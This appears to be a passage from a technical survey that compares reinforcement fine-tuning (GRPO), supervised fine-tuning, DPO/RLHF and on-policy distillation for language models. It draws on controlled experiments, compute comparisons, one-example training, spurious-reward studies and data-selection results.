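*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why RLHF tends to outperform DPO in practice. This is puzzling because the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, implies that training a reward model first can only lose information about what people prefer. The paper also proves that RLHF produces the same model as DPO if the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of preferences and both stages reach their exact optimum.

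They reproduced the gap by training Pythia models, a family of small open models, to summarize Reddit posts. They trained one version by applying DPO directly to human comparisons. For the other, they fit a reward model to the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per post, and applied DPO to the summaries that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. Both versions used the same optimizer and settings, and neither had extra human data. The version with the reward model won more often when GPT-4o judged the summaries. Its advantage stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points when they trained both versions on smaller fractions of the data.

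Their explanation is that a rule for recognizing a good answer can be simpler than a rule for writing one, and that neural networks can learn simpler rules from fewer examples. In their maze example, a model learning to check routes only has to learn that good ones reach the exit without crossing a wall, while a model learning to produce routes directly must learn which way to turn at every junction. Reinforcement learning then searches only for a model that does well under the simple rule, which excludes other models that would have fitted the same comparisons.

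They tested this on tasks where checking a summary is as hard as writing one, so the advantage should disappear. For two-word summaries, the reward model improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most. They also tried ranking summaries by ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. A model can learn to predict that score only by learning what the references contain, which is as hard as writing them. The reward model brought no improvement there, even though further DPO training raised the score slightly, which shows that improvement was possible. The two-word result is weaker evidence, because summaries that short may leave any method little room to improve. Other tests counted against rival explanations. For example, nearly tripling the number of prompts for the second version made almost no difference.

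RFT with an exact check is the extreme case of this idea, since the model doesn't have to learn the checking rule at all. But the experiments compared two ways of using preference data, so they don't directly compare RFT with SFT on demonstrations. The argument also applies better to some RFT graders than to others. A unit test is far simpler than the program it tests, but a grader that measures overlap with a long reference text contains as much information as a demonstration, and the developer has to write the same text either way.

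### What the arguments predict

The arguments point to different conditions under which RFT should learn more than SFT from the same number of labelled examples.

| Argument | RFT should do better when | RFT should do no better, or worse, when |
|---|---|---|
| Scores carry few bits | The model succeeds about half the time, or the grader gives fine-grained scores | Success is very rare, or the task is to memorize arbitrary facts |
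| Demonstrations contain irrelevant detail | Demonstrations are long and written in a style unlike the model's | The wording itself matters, as with a house style |
| One label can score many answers | Labels are expensive, compute is cheap and the model's answers vary | The model repeats the same answer, right or wrong |
| Checking is simpler than producing | The task takes many steps but has a short check | Answers are very short, or the check needs a long reference text |

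They also differ on the effect of larger datasets. Swamy and colleagues expect the advantage of learning a checker to vanish once there is enough data to determine the right behaviour in every situation, although they saw no sign of this with the data they had. If irrelevant detail is the main problem, some of the gap would remain even with more demonstrations by the same writers. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, lists as unsolved the question of when pass/fail rewards are statistically sufficient and when richer supervision is necessary.

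Rewriting the demonstrations in the model's own style, while keeping their content, could separate the explanations. If SFT then caught up with RFT, unfamiliar wording would probably be the cause of the gap. If SFT still lagged, RFT's advantage would more likely come from practice on fresh answers or from the simplicity of the check.

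## Controlled experiments that train both ways on the same task

To test the theoretical predictions about when a model should learn more from each method, researchers train copies of one model with both methods on the same task. Two such experiments from autumn 2026 seem to contradict each other. Sagtani and Garg found that demonstrations gave a small model nearly all of its improvement, and that GRPO added very little, whether it followed the demonstrations or replaced them. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, found that GRPO beat a form of SFT by 8 to 11 percentage points.

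### A task where demonstrations won

Sagtani and Garg wrote a program that generates faulty training jobs for language models. The model being tested receives the job's configuration, some performance figures and extracts from the log. It must return the fault codes, any quantities it had to calculate and the corrected settings. A second program checks each part and gives partial credit, so scores range from 0 to 1. Some problems contain several faults, and some have a prominent log line that points to the wrong cause.

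Sagtani and Garg originally planned to compare SFT and GRPO directly on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. In a pilot, one pass of SFT through 1,200 demonstrations raised the score on hard problems from 0.311 to 0.785, while 15 steps of GRPO raised it only to 0.314. They then changed their main question to what GRPO adds after SFT, and specified the new tests before the full runs.

| Training | 200 hard problems | 241 problems in new variants |
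|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| GRPO, 60 steps | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| SFT, two passes | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| SFT, then 60 steps of GRPO | 0.830 | 0.858 |

The main test covered problems with interacting faults and problems that need a calculation. On such problems in the hard set, GRPO after SFT gained 0.22 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51). On those in the new variants, it gained 0.33 points, and the interval just excluded zero.

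The GRPO runs were short, though. Each had 60 steps of 16 prompts, or 960 prompts, so GRPO didn't get through the 1,200 training problems even once, while SFT went through all of them twice. With eight answers per prompt, GRPO trained on 7,680 answers. The study also used only one model, one random seed and one conservative learning rate, and its computing cost $8.69 in total. Sagtani and Garg limit their conclusion to this scale.

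SFT had ideal training data because the program that generated each problem also produced the correct answer, so every demonstration was correct and cost nothing to write. A company with 1,200 real failures would have to pay engineers to diagnose them, and some of the diagnoses would be wrong.

### A task where GRPO won

Chaudhry's task is a chain of instructions about whole numbers, adapted from earlier work by Bauer and colleagues. In one test problem, the model must take the integers from 3 to 51, keep those divisible by 8, square them, reverse their digits and find the median (652, the lower of the two middle values). The experiment used a LoRA adapter on Qwen3-4B-Base, which has had no post-training.

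The experiment used no outside demonstrations. For SFT, it used rejection-sampling fine-tuning, with 192 answers per prompt sampled once from the original model. GRPO used the same answer checker and ran for 300 steps, each with eight prompts and eight answers per prompt. Both methods therefore had 19,200 sampled answers on each of two 100-prompt sets, one easy and one of mixed difficulty. A third, curated set contained only the 73 mixed-difficulty prompts that the original model had solved between one and seven times in eight attempts, so rejection sampling had only 14,016 answers on it.

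To make sure that GRPO wasn't just outperforming a badly tuned baseline, Chaudhry tried 27 settings for rejection-sampling fine-tuning and used a single published recipe for GRPO. Each main arm ran with three random seeds.

| Training | Test accuracy | Accuracy of sampled answers | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 42.5% | 98.0% |
| Rejection sampling, easy prompts | 65.9% | 53.5% | 94.0% |
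| Rejection sampling, mixed prompts | 69.6% | 54.4% | 96.3% |
| Rejection sampling, curated prompts | 66.9% | 51.2% | 95.3% |
| Three rounds of rejection sampling, curated prompts | 70.1% | 58.5% | 96.7% |
| GRPO, easy prompts | 74.3% | 70.1% | 95.7% |
| GRPO, mixed prompts | 78.8% | 77.1% | 96.3% |
| GRPO, curated prompts | 77.8% | 76.3% | 96.7% |
| GRPO, reward for format only | 63.7% | 60.3% | 94.0% |
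| GRPO, random reward | 47.7% | 33.6% | 91.0% |

Test accuracy is measured with the model always picking the most probable next token. The other two columns use random sampling. Pass@64 is the share of problems for which at least one of 64 sampled answers is correct, measured here on 100 problems.

GRPO beat rejection sampling by 8.4 points on the easy prompts, 9.2 on the mixed ones and 10.9 on the curated ones. Most of the difference came from hard problems. The original model solved 29% of these, the rejection-sampling models 23% to 30%, and the GRPO models 41% to 58%.

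The last two rows are controls with one seed each. The random reward made the model much worse, so GRPO's gain was not a side effect of the training procedure. Rewarding any clearly stated final answer, right or wrong, lowered test accuracy slightly but raised the accuracy of sampled answers by 18 points, about half the gain from the real reward on the same prompts. Test accuracy therefore better measures what the model learned about the task.

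The pass@64 results show that GRPO made the model more reliable without widening the range of problems it could solve. Given 64 attempts, the original model already solved 98 of the 100 problems. The trained models solved slightly fewer, though the difference is within the margin of error for so few problems.

Answer length complicates the comparison, because Chaudhry cut answers off at 4,352 tokens and marked truncated ones wrong, and GRPO taught the model to write longer answers. Truncation can't explain GRPO's lead on the test problems, which would still be 6.0 to 7.8 points if every truncated answer from the rejection-sampling models counted as correct. On a separate set of harder problems, up to 55% of the GRPO models' answers were truncated, and Chaudhry draws no conclusion from that set. Doubling the limit at test time increased GRPO's lead with the curated prompts to 15.0 points on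 the test problems and 11.5 on the harder set.

### Why a model learns less from its own correct answers

The model had written all of Chaudhry's SFT data, so none of the wording was unfamiliar to it. SFT still fell behind RFT, so something other than wording must account for at least part of the gap.

One likely cause is the mix of prompts. A prompt the model solves seven times in eight supplies seven times as many accepted answers as one it solves once in eight. GRPO gives the two prompts equal weight, since groups with one and with seven correct answers have the same sum of positive advantages (2.65). Hard problems made up 34 of the 100 mixed prompts but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 accepted answers. Limiting the number of accepted answers per prompt might narrow the gap, but Chaudhry didn't test this.

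Chaudhry did test a cruder filter by running rejection-sampling fine-tuning on only the curated prompts. GRPO learns nothing from groups of responses with identical scores, so its advantage might come simply from ignoring uninformative prompts. Chaudhry predicted that training on the curated prompts would recover most of the gap, but rejection-sampling fine-tuning did 2.7 points worse on them than on the full mixed set.

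Another cause is that the answers go out of date. In the three-round version, the improved model wrote new answers before each round, which recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points, or about 30%. This estimate is rough because testing the same model on a different machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points, and the three-round version also took more training steps. The other 7.7 points could come from learning from wrong answers, from GRPO's higher learning rate and larger number of samples, or from its much more frequent resampling.

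Frequent resampling probably matters a good deal. Chaudhry cites work by Xiong and colleagues in which training only on correct answers, sampled at every iteration, performed nearly as well as GRPO. This fits the results of Xie and colleagues. Chaudhry's experiment shows that GRPO beats SFT on one old batch of the model's own answers, but that is a weaker baseline than the best filtering methods.

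Rejection sampling did not always use less compute than GRPO either. On the easy prompts, its selected run took 21.3 GPU-hours of training, compared with 15.5 for GRPO, because it made eight passes through a large set of accepted answers. On the curated prompts, it took 5.9 GPU-hours, compared with 25.1 for GRPO. These figures exclude the time spent sampling the initial answers and trying other settings.

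Marsili and Gkioxari (2025), in *No Labels, No Problem*, made a similar comparison on questions about images. Their system, VALOR, uses an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short programs that call vision tools, for example to locate a sofa and estimate its size. They trained it with GRPO on 800 questions without reference answers. They used code to check the format and syntax of each program, and Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge four other qualities, such as whether the plan covered every spatial relationship in the question. For comparison, they ran SFT on the outputs from VALOR's training that scored at least 0.7 out of 1.

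| Benchmark | SFT on high-scoring outputs | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Omni3D-Bench (3D reasoning) | 38.3% | 44.0% |
| RoboSpatial (spatial reasoning) | 64.5% | 69.5% |
| CountBenchQA (counting) | 74.5% | 75.9% |

The untrained model scored 37.5% on Omni3D-Bench with a slightly weaker object detector, so SFT hardly helped there. The result agrees with Chaudhry's but is less certain. Only 100 Omni3D-Bench questions were available for testing, so the gap is about six questions. The 0.7 threshold may also have let flawed programs into the SFT data, whereas under GRPO they would have received a lower reward than flawless ones. When Marsili and Gkioxari marked 100 outputs by hand, Gemini's marks matched theirs 87% of the time, and most of its errors came from marking too strictly.

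### What separates the two results

Much of the apparent contradiction comes from what each study calls SFT.

| | Sagtani and Garg | Chaudhry |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the SFT answers | A program that knows the solution | The model itself |
| Training prompts | 1,200 | 73 to 100 |
| Answers GRPO sampled | 7,680 | 19,200 |
| Answers per prompt, on average | about 6 | 192 to 263 |
| Untrained model | 0.31 with partial credit | 42.5% of sampled answers correct |

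Sagtani and Garg's demonstrations gave the model correct answers that it could rarely have produced itself, while Chaudhry's SFT data contained only what the model could already do. The findings are compatible because GRPO can be a better way than SFT to learn from a model's own attempts, while a model learns more from good demonstrations than from either method applied to its own attempts. Neither experiment included the comparison that would settle this. Chaudhry's program could have written perfect step-by-step solutions for SFT, and Sagtani and Garg could have tried rejection sampling.

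The other big difference is the amount of training. Chaudhry's GRPO runs sampled at least 30 times as many answers per prompt as Sagtani and Garg's. Sagtani and Garg's GRPO score on hard problems rose from 0.314 after 15 steps to 0.325 after 60. A longer run might have gained more, but it would have needed a much larger gain to reach 0.828.

Good demonstrations don't always help. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), a model writes or repairs code until a verifier can prove it correct. On both tasks, SFT on the benchmark's solutions made the model worse than it was without training, while reinforcement learning improved it. The paper's explanation is that a finished proof doesn't show which repair to try when the current one fails. Each demonstration was also a single reply, so SFT may have taught the model to stop using the verifier's feedback. By contrast,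 Sagtani and Garg's demonstrations matched their task, which requires one structured answer.

Jesson's *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?*, written for the software firm TensorZero, compares OpenAI's RFT and SFT services on three tasks and shows how much the result can depend on the task. In data extraction, RFT helped when examples were scarce, but SFT on a larger dataset did better and cost much less. In a coding task where the model works as an agent, RFT helped and SFT failed. In customer service, SFT worked better, and RFT made the model worse. With equal datasets, RFT cost 100 to 700 times as much as SFT.

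**Whether the demonstrations included reasoning** doesn't explain the differences in results well. Sagtani and Garg's demonstrations included intermediate quantities but no long explanation, and SFT worked, but Chaudhry's SFT data contained complete reasoning, and test accuracy barely changed. *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL*, a study of models that handle images and text, found that SFT on long reasoning improved a model's performance on difficult questions but made its answers wordier and worsened its performance on simple ones.

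**The starting success rate** matters most when the grader gives no partial credit. In the verified-code experiments, one version of reinforcement learning scored an answer 1 if the proof succeeded and 0 otherwise, while another gave credit for each condition the verifier could prove. The two did about equally well at repairing annotations (75.2% and 76.7%). On writing code, the all-or-nothing reward reached 71.0% and the graded one 93.5%, because many groups contained no complete success. Sagtani and Garg's GRPO also used partial credit and still learned little, so a low starting rate probably doesn't fully explain their result.

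**Whether errors are random or systematic** probably explains more about how GRPO performs after SFT. Chaudhry's original model got 42.5% of sampled answers right but solved almost every problem within 64 attempts. Its errors varied between attempts, so groups usually contained both right and wrong answers. After Sagtani and Garg's SFT, three answers to the same imperfectly solved problem received identical scores on 95 of 160 hard problems. When all the scores in a group are identical, GRPO has no differences to learn from. This evidence is suggestive at best, because identical scores can hide different mistakes and three answers are fewer than the eight in a GRPO group. Sagtani and Garg call the explanation a hypothesis and propose testing it on tasks that leave random errors after SFT.

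None of these experiments trained an RLHF or DPO arm on the same task, so they don't show how RFT compares with preference training.

### Document parsing: the same methods with different results

In document parsing, a model converts an image of a page into structured text such as Markdown. The task should suit both supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning, because many demonstrations exist and a program can compare the output with the correct text.

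Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Post-Training*, nevertheless found that SFT made a negligible difference to PDF-to-Markdown conversion, especially for complex tables and formulas, while reinforcement learning improved it substantially. They conclude that SFT mainly learns the predictable syntax of a layout and reinforcement learning improves the content. In a table, for example, SFT may learn where the rows and columns go but still leave wrong numbers in the cells. A misread digit is one token among hundreds in the SFT loss, but a grader that compares the final table can penalize it as heavily as the developer wants. The best results came from SFT for structure followed by reinforcement learning for content.

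*Infinity Parser* (2025) compares both training methods at equal dataset sizes. Its overall edit-distance scores measure how much of the output would have to change to match the reference, so lower is better.

| Training examples | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.332 | 0.275 |
| 10,000 | 0.353 | 0.310 |
| 15,000 | 0.374 | 0.324 |
| 22,000 | 0.375 | 0.260 |

On this measure, reinforcement learning with 5,000 examples did better than SFT with 22,000. But SFT got steadily worse as data was added, and reinforcement learning also got worse until the last increase, which suggests that something other than the amount of data affected the scores. On a second error measure, SFT improved with more data, from 0.257 to 0.166. Reinforcement learning nearly matched that with 5,000 examples (0.168) and reached 0.123 with 22,000.

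The results were different for the successor model. According to the *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026), SFT brought large and consistent gains over the pretrained model, and reinforcement learning then added smaller ones. For the smaller of its two models, reinforcement learning after SFT raised the score on olmOCR-Bench, a document-reading test, from 85.5 to 86.0, and the score on DocLayNet, a layout test, from 63.29 to 64.97.

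These results may differ because the models had different amounts left to learn. In *Dissecting Post-Training*, SFT had a negligible effect when models had to write Markdown directly, a format that current models already know well. Infinity-Parser2 also trains on tasks such as locating page elements and converting charts to tables, where the model has more structure to learn. None of the papers isolates this factor, so this explanation is a guess.

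### What RFT adds after SFT

A common approach is to run SFT, then RFT, and compare the final model with the one before either stage. This comparison can credit RFT with gains that came from SFT. In Sagtani and Garg's experiment, the full pipeline gained 51.8 points on the new variants, and 51.5 of them came from SFT.

RFT often adds less when the SFT is better. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) trained models to write programs that combine operations at different depths. With 100 depth-2 examples in the SFT data, GRPO improved the results for a given number of attempts. With 250, its largest gain was 1.2 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The model with more SFT data, given 64 attempts, matched the GRPO-trained model given 512. GRPO made no detectable difference at depths 3 and 4 from any starting point, and adding reasoning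 to the SFT examples didn't change that.

Room to improve is evidently not enough for RL to help much. Sagtani and Garg's SFT model was 17.2 points short of a perfect score on hard problems, and GRPO closed only about 1% of that gap. In August 2026, Microsoft's *When Does RL Actually Help Fine-Tuning?* reached the same conclusion from a controlled comparison on a structured-output task using ABO, a public dataset.

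*A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) argues that GRPO can improve an agent only if sampling actions already works better than taking the most probable one, because GRPO learns from sampled actions. In its tests on a small agent that operates websites, GRPO added nothing after SFT, while expert supervision raised the original model's score by 30 points in a pilot. The agent already did better when it took its most probable action than when it sampled.

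Chaudhry's results show that that condition does not hold in general. The untrained model scored 67.3% with its most probable answers and only 42.5% with sampled ones, yet GRPO raised the first score to as much as 78.8%. The condition may still hold for agents like this one, which can already do the task and rarely find anything better by sampling.

Before starting RFT, it is more useful to check whether the model succeeds at least occasionally over many attempts than to look at its score after SFT. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. A high score after SFT did not reliably predict a high score after GRPO, partly because SFT on simple or uniform data can raise the SFT score without improving the GRPO score. Some models with better SFT scores ended up substantially worse than models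 that had skipped SFT. Pass@k with a large k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, was a good predictor, as was the loss on reasoning examples held out from SFT.

A developer can use pass@64 to check whether a model has successes for RFT to reinforce, but not to predict how much better RFT will do than more SFT. Chaudhry's original model and rejection-sampling models all had pass@64 of at least 94%, so the measure would hardly distinguish between them.

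### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation combines practice on the model's own answers with feedback on every token. The model in training, called the student, answers the prompts itself, as in RFT. A stronger model, the teacher, then rates each token by how likely it would have been to write it at that point. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* uses the difference in log-probability as the token's advantage:

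$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_\theta$ the student, and $y_{<t}$ the answer up to that token. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 1%, the advantage is $\ln(0.01/0.5) = -3.9$. If the teacher gives it 60%, the advantage is +0.18. The update needs neither a grader nor a reference answer.

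The method can locate a mistake within an answer, while a single score for the whole answer can only show that there is one. In one example, a question about ice cubes in a frying pan looks like arithmetic, but the answer is zero because the ice melts. The student did the arithmetic and got the wrong answer. The teacher strongly penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of thought and hardly penalized the final answer, which followed predictably from them. Ordinary SFT on the teacher's answers would not train the student on its own mistakes.

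The best-known compute comparison is in the Qwen3 Technical Report. A model already trained on a teacher's answers reached 67.6% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, after 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. On-policy distillation from the same starting point reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours. Thinking Machines Lab also used on-policy distillation, raising an 8-billion-parameter model from 60% to 70% on the same test in about 150 steps. It estimates that this took 9 to 30 times less computation than reaching 70% with more SFT, depending on whether the teacher's answers already exist. The lab extrapolated the SFT figure from 400,000 prompts to 2 million.

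Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*, challenged the claim that on-policy distillation (OPD) generally needs less compute than GRPO. They counted every arithmetic operation during training. GRPO needs about $10N_s$ operations per generated token, where $N_s$ is the number of parameters in the student. Distillation adds $2N_t$ for a teacher with $N_t$ parameters. With a 4-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, distillation needs 2.6 times as many operations per token, so the student has to learn much more from each token for distillation to use less compute overall.

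Distillation from ready-made teachers usually didn't beat GRPO. On a coding benchmark, GRPO reached 46.4% after 0.6 exaFLOP (0.6 billion billion operations). Distillation from an 8-billion-parameter teacher peaked at 36.7% after 45.7 exaFLOP, and distillation from a 32-billion-parameter teacher did worse. The students' answers also grew longer until they hit the length limit, so each training step took more compute. Sampling one answer per prompt instead of eight let distillation beat GRPO on mathematics, but not on code or on a mix of subjects.

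GRPO also did better than distillation in a setting where distillation should have had the greatest advantage. The test used held-out problems similar to ones that the student had failed in all 32 attempts but the teacher solved more than 60% of the time. This result is plausible because some of the original problems were probably within the student's reach, since a model with a 1% success rate has a 72% chance of failing 32 times in a row. Success on one problem can also carry over to others.

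Distillation was far more efficient when the teacher was a copy of the student that had already gone through GRPO. With one answer per prompt, the student matched the teacher in mathematics with 50 times less computation than GRPO had needed. But the GRPO run has to be done first to create the teacher. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that, for one model, creating the teacher took about 1,243 GPU-hours and distilling it took 57. After training on roughly similar numbers of tokens, the distilled student scored 14.03, and a student trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 10.17.

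The studies may disagree partly because they use different measures of compute. Counting operations makes the teacher seem to add a lot of computation, though it can process a finished answer in parallel and so takes relatively little time. In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), complete runs on 64 processors took 82 hours with distillation and 75 with GRPO for a 4-billion-parameter student, and 88 and 90 hours for a 9-billion-parameter one. Distillation would therefore have to need fewer steps to save much time. The starting model could also matter, since the Qwen3 and Thinking Machines Lab experiments began after extensive SFT on reasoning. However, Liu and colleagues also gave some students SFT on reasoning first, and GRPO remained ahead.

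To give one model several skills, developers can train a specialist in each by reinforcement learning and distil them all into one student. Liu and colleagues found that this matched GRPO on combined mathematics and coding data with 42% less computation, counting the computation used to train the specialists. Lambert lists DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra among the models that use this approach. Distillation can also make a model cheaper to run. The *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a document parser whose developers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with SFT and reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a 0.8-billion-parameter model for deployment.

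A developer without a suitable teacher can use a copy of the model as the teacher by giving that copy extra information, such as a verified solution. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026) tested adding this self-distillation to GRPO in twelve settings. The average score fell from 49.7 to 43.1, and training took 19% more GPU-hours.

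## Experiments with very small training sets

Chaudhry's GRPO runs improved a model using only 73 to 100 prompts, and other researchers have reported large gains from a single prompt. These results are the most striking support for the idea that RFT needs little data. But interpreting them also requires knowing, among other things, how the researchers chose the prompts, how many answers the model sampled and how much it would have improved with a meaningless reward.

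### Training on one problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized in mathematics, with GRPO on one problem. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached in a separate run on 1,209 problems that included this one. Its average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% for the larger set.

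Another problem worked about as well. It gives the pressure of wind on a sail at one speed, and the model must find the speed that would produce a higher pressure on a larger sail. The answer is the cube root of 2,048, about 12.70, although the dataset's label is 12.8. Before training, the model could usually do everything except the cube root. In 128 attempts, 58% of its answers were 12.7 or 12.70, and only 6% were 12.8.

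The model learned to match the label within 100 steps, but its average test score rose by another 3.4 points by step 1,540. This is surprising, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all correct. The later progress probably came from occasional wrong answers and from an entropy bonus, an extra term in the objective that encourages varied output. Without the bonus, the model improved little after step 150. Late in training, its reasoning on the sail problem turned into multilingual gibberish mixed with the correct calculation, yet its answers to test problems stayed readable.

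To choose candidates, the team first trained the model on all 1,209 problems and ranked them by how much its success on each one varied. This ranking requires every label, so it saves no labelling work. It also made little difference, because 12 of the 14 problems they tried individually raised the MATH-500 score by 28 to 38 points, including some from the bottom of the ranking. Of the other two, one had a wrong label and one was too hard. The model almost never earned a reward on either, but its score still rose by 18 and 9 points, respectively.

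Further runs on the sail problem show how much of the gain depended on the label:

| Training | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Entropy bonus only, no reward | 63.4% |
| Full method, label "4" | 57.0% |
| Full method, label "929725" | 64.4% |
| Full method, label "12.7" | 73.4% |
| Full method, label "12.8" | 74.8% |
| Reward only, no entropy bonus, label "12.8" | 71.8% |

The model has practically no chance of answering 929725, so that run had no useful reward. It still gained 28 points, and training with the real label gained only about 10 more. These scores are all somewhat inflated because they are the best from any point in each run. Much of the gain made without useful reward probably came from learning to finish an answer. In one example, the untrained model kept repeating "Highlight" and never gave a result. Wang, Yang and colleagues attribute a large part of the improvement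 to such fixes, both when training on some of the single problems and when training on the full dataset.

The effect was much smaller in a model from another family. With the sail problem alone, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average over the six tests rose from 22.4% to 40.2%, close to the 42.8% it reached with the full set of 1,209 problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average rose from 17.5% to 19.0% with the one problem, and to only 19.8% with the full set.

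### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested how much a model could improve if the reward had nothing to do with correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500, with several different rewards:

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
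| The correct answer, with one training problem | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the box that marks a final result | 13.8 |

Zhu and Kang dispute the result for wrong answers because many of the supposedly wrong labels were correct. That objection doesn't apply to the coin toss. Training on a single correctly labelled problem raised the score by only 4.6 points more than the coin toss did, so a gain of 26 points doesn't show that the model learned much from that problem.

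Scoring answers by coin toss should, in theory, teach a model nothing, because the score is independent of the answer and the average policy gradient is therefore zero. Shao and colleagues suspected that GRPO's clipping is why it has an effect anyway. Under the usual limits, a token that starts with a probability of 90% can never reach its upper limit of 108%, so clipping restricts only its decreases. A token that starts at 1% can reach both limits. Over many coin tosses, likely tokens would therefore gain probability at the expense of unlikely ones, and the model would do more of what it already tends to do.

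One such tendency in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is to reason by writing Python code, even though the model can't run it. About 65% of its answers included code before training, and over 90% did afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. Even if every answer had used code and the accuracy of such answers had stayed at 60.9%, the total gain would have been 11.5 points, so the switch to code can explain only about half of the gain from the coin toss.

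Memorization may explain some of the rest. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, cites a test in which models saw the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the remaining text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues similarly found that correct labels had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended. The other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

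In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation that doesn't depend on contaminated tests. A more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce, so training with random rewards does it less harm and is more likely to help. They also argue that the clipping effect is too small to account for the gains.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found evidence that neither memorization nor the mix of right and wrong answers is the full explanation. They used newly generated arithmetic problems and intermediate versions of OLMo-2 7B published by its developers. In one experiment, they trained two versions on the same answers with the same random scores. One version came from the end of pretraining, and the other had gone through a little of the next stage, which uses more curated data. When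 the later version had written the answers, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. The difference must therefore come from what each version had already learned.

Results varied widely between runs, so a single run with a small dataset can mislead. In one set of 16 runs, the later version gained 4.5 points on average, but the best run raised its score from 13.5% to 80.0%. A developer with no labels also couldn't tell which of the 16 models to keep.

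The effect of random rewards depends on the model and the task. Shao and colleagues found little improvement or a decline in the standard Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, and Chaudhry's random-reward control made a Qwen3 model much worse. When Shao and colleagues repeated the one-example method on ten models, it worked on the Qwen models but often failed on the others. The strongest one-example results therefore apply mainly to Qwen models and mathematics.

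Small training sets can also produce an apparent gain by changing how a model presents its answers. In an example from *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B wrote "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" before reinforcement learning and put the same B in a box afterwards. A scoring program that looked only in the box counted just the second answer. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice tests, the average gain was 22.5 points with commonly used scoring programs and 4.0 points with a program that accepted both forms. The problem hardly affected a 32-billion-parameter pair, or ordinary mathematics questions, where the untrained models already boxed nearly all the answers they stated. Rescoring the untrained model's answers with a more lenient program is an easy way to check for this problem.

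### Which hundred prompts

In *Learning from Less*, Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on problems they generated with programs, so memorized test answers are unlikely to explain their results. The problems came in three families: questions such as how many integers from 1 to 100 are even and divisible by 3, questions about graphs, and questions about objects moving on a grid. The researchers called a problem easy if at least two thirds of ten existing models solved it. They then trained with GRPO on 100, 200 or 500 problems, either all easy or an equal mix of easy, medium and hard.

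| Training set | Untrained | 100 problems | 200 problems | 500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, all easy | 31.3% | 21.9% | 40.0% | 44.2% |
| Counting, mixed | 31.3% | 44.2% | 43.4% | 35.5% |
| Graphs, all easy | 29.4% | 33.3% | 32.9% | 36.5% |
| Graphs, mixed | 29.4% | 29.1% | 32.7% | 34.0% |
| Grid, all easy | 26.1% | 49.9% | 56.7% | 53.1% |
| Grid, mixed | 26.1% | 56.6% | 54.3% | 55.7% |

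On the counting task, training on 100 mixed problems gave the same accuracy as training on 500 easy ones, which is where the paper gets its headline figure of up to five times the sample efficiency. That figure compares two RFT datasets. Bauer and colleagues didn't train with SFT, so their experiment provides no evidence that RFT needs fewer examples than SFT.

The factor of five is also imprecise. Each setting had one run, and the counting test had 200 questions, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points. The model trained on 200 easy problems was only 4.2 points behind, so the true factor could be closer to two. The test also mixed easy, medium and hard problems, which favours training on the same mixture.

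On graph problems, training on the easy ones worked better at every training set size. The harder problems had larger graphs, and the model often reached the limit of 2,048 tokens before giving an answer the grader could read. A mixed dataset therefore helps only if the model can finish the hard problems.

More data sometimes made the results worse because the number of training steps was fixed. The counting runs had 300 steps of 8 prompts each, so each problem came up about 24 times in a set of 100 but only about 5 times in a set of 500. Validation scores for the mixed sets were still rising when training ended. Too little variety also hurt training. The run with 100 easy counting problems became unstable after step 150 and ended with a lower score than the untrained model, while the run with 100 mixed problems stayed stable.

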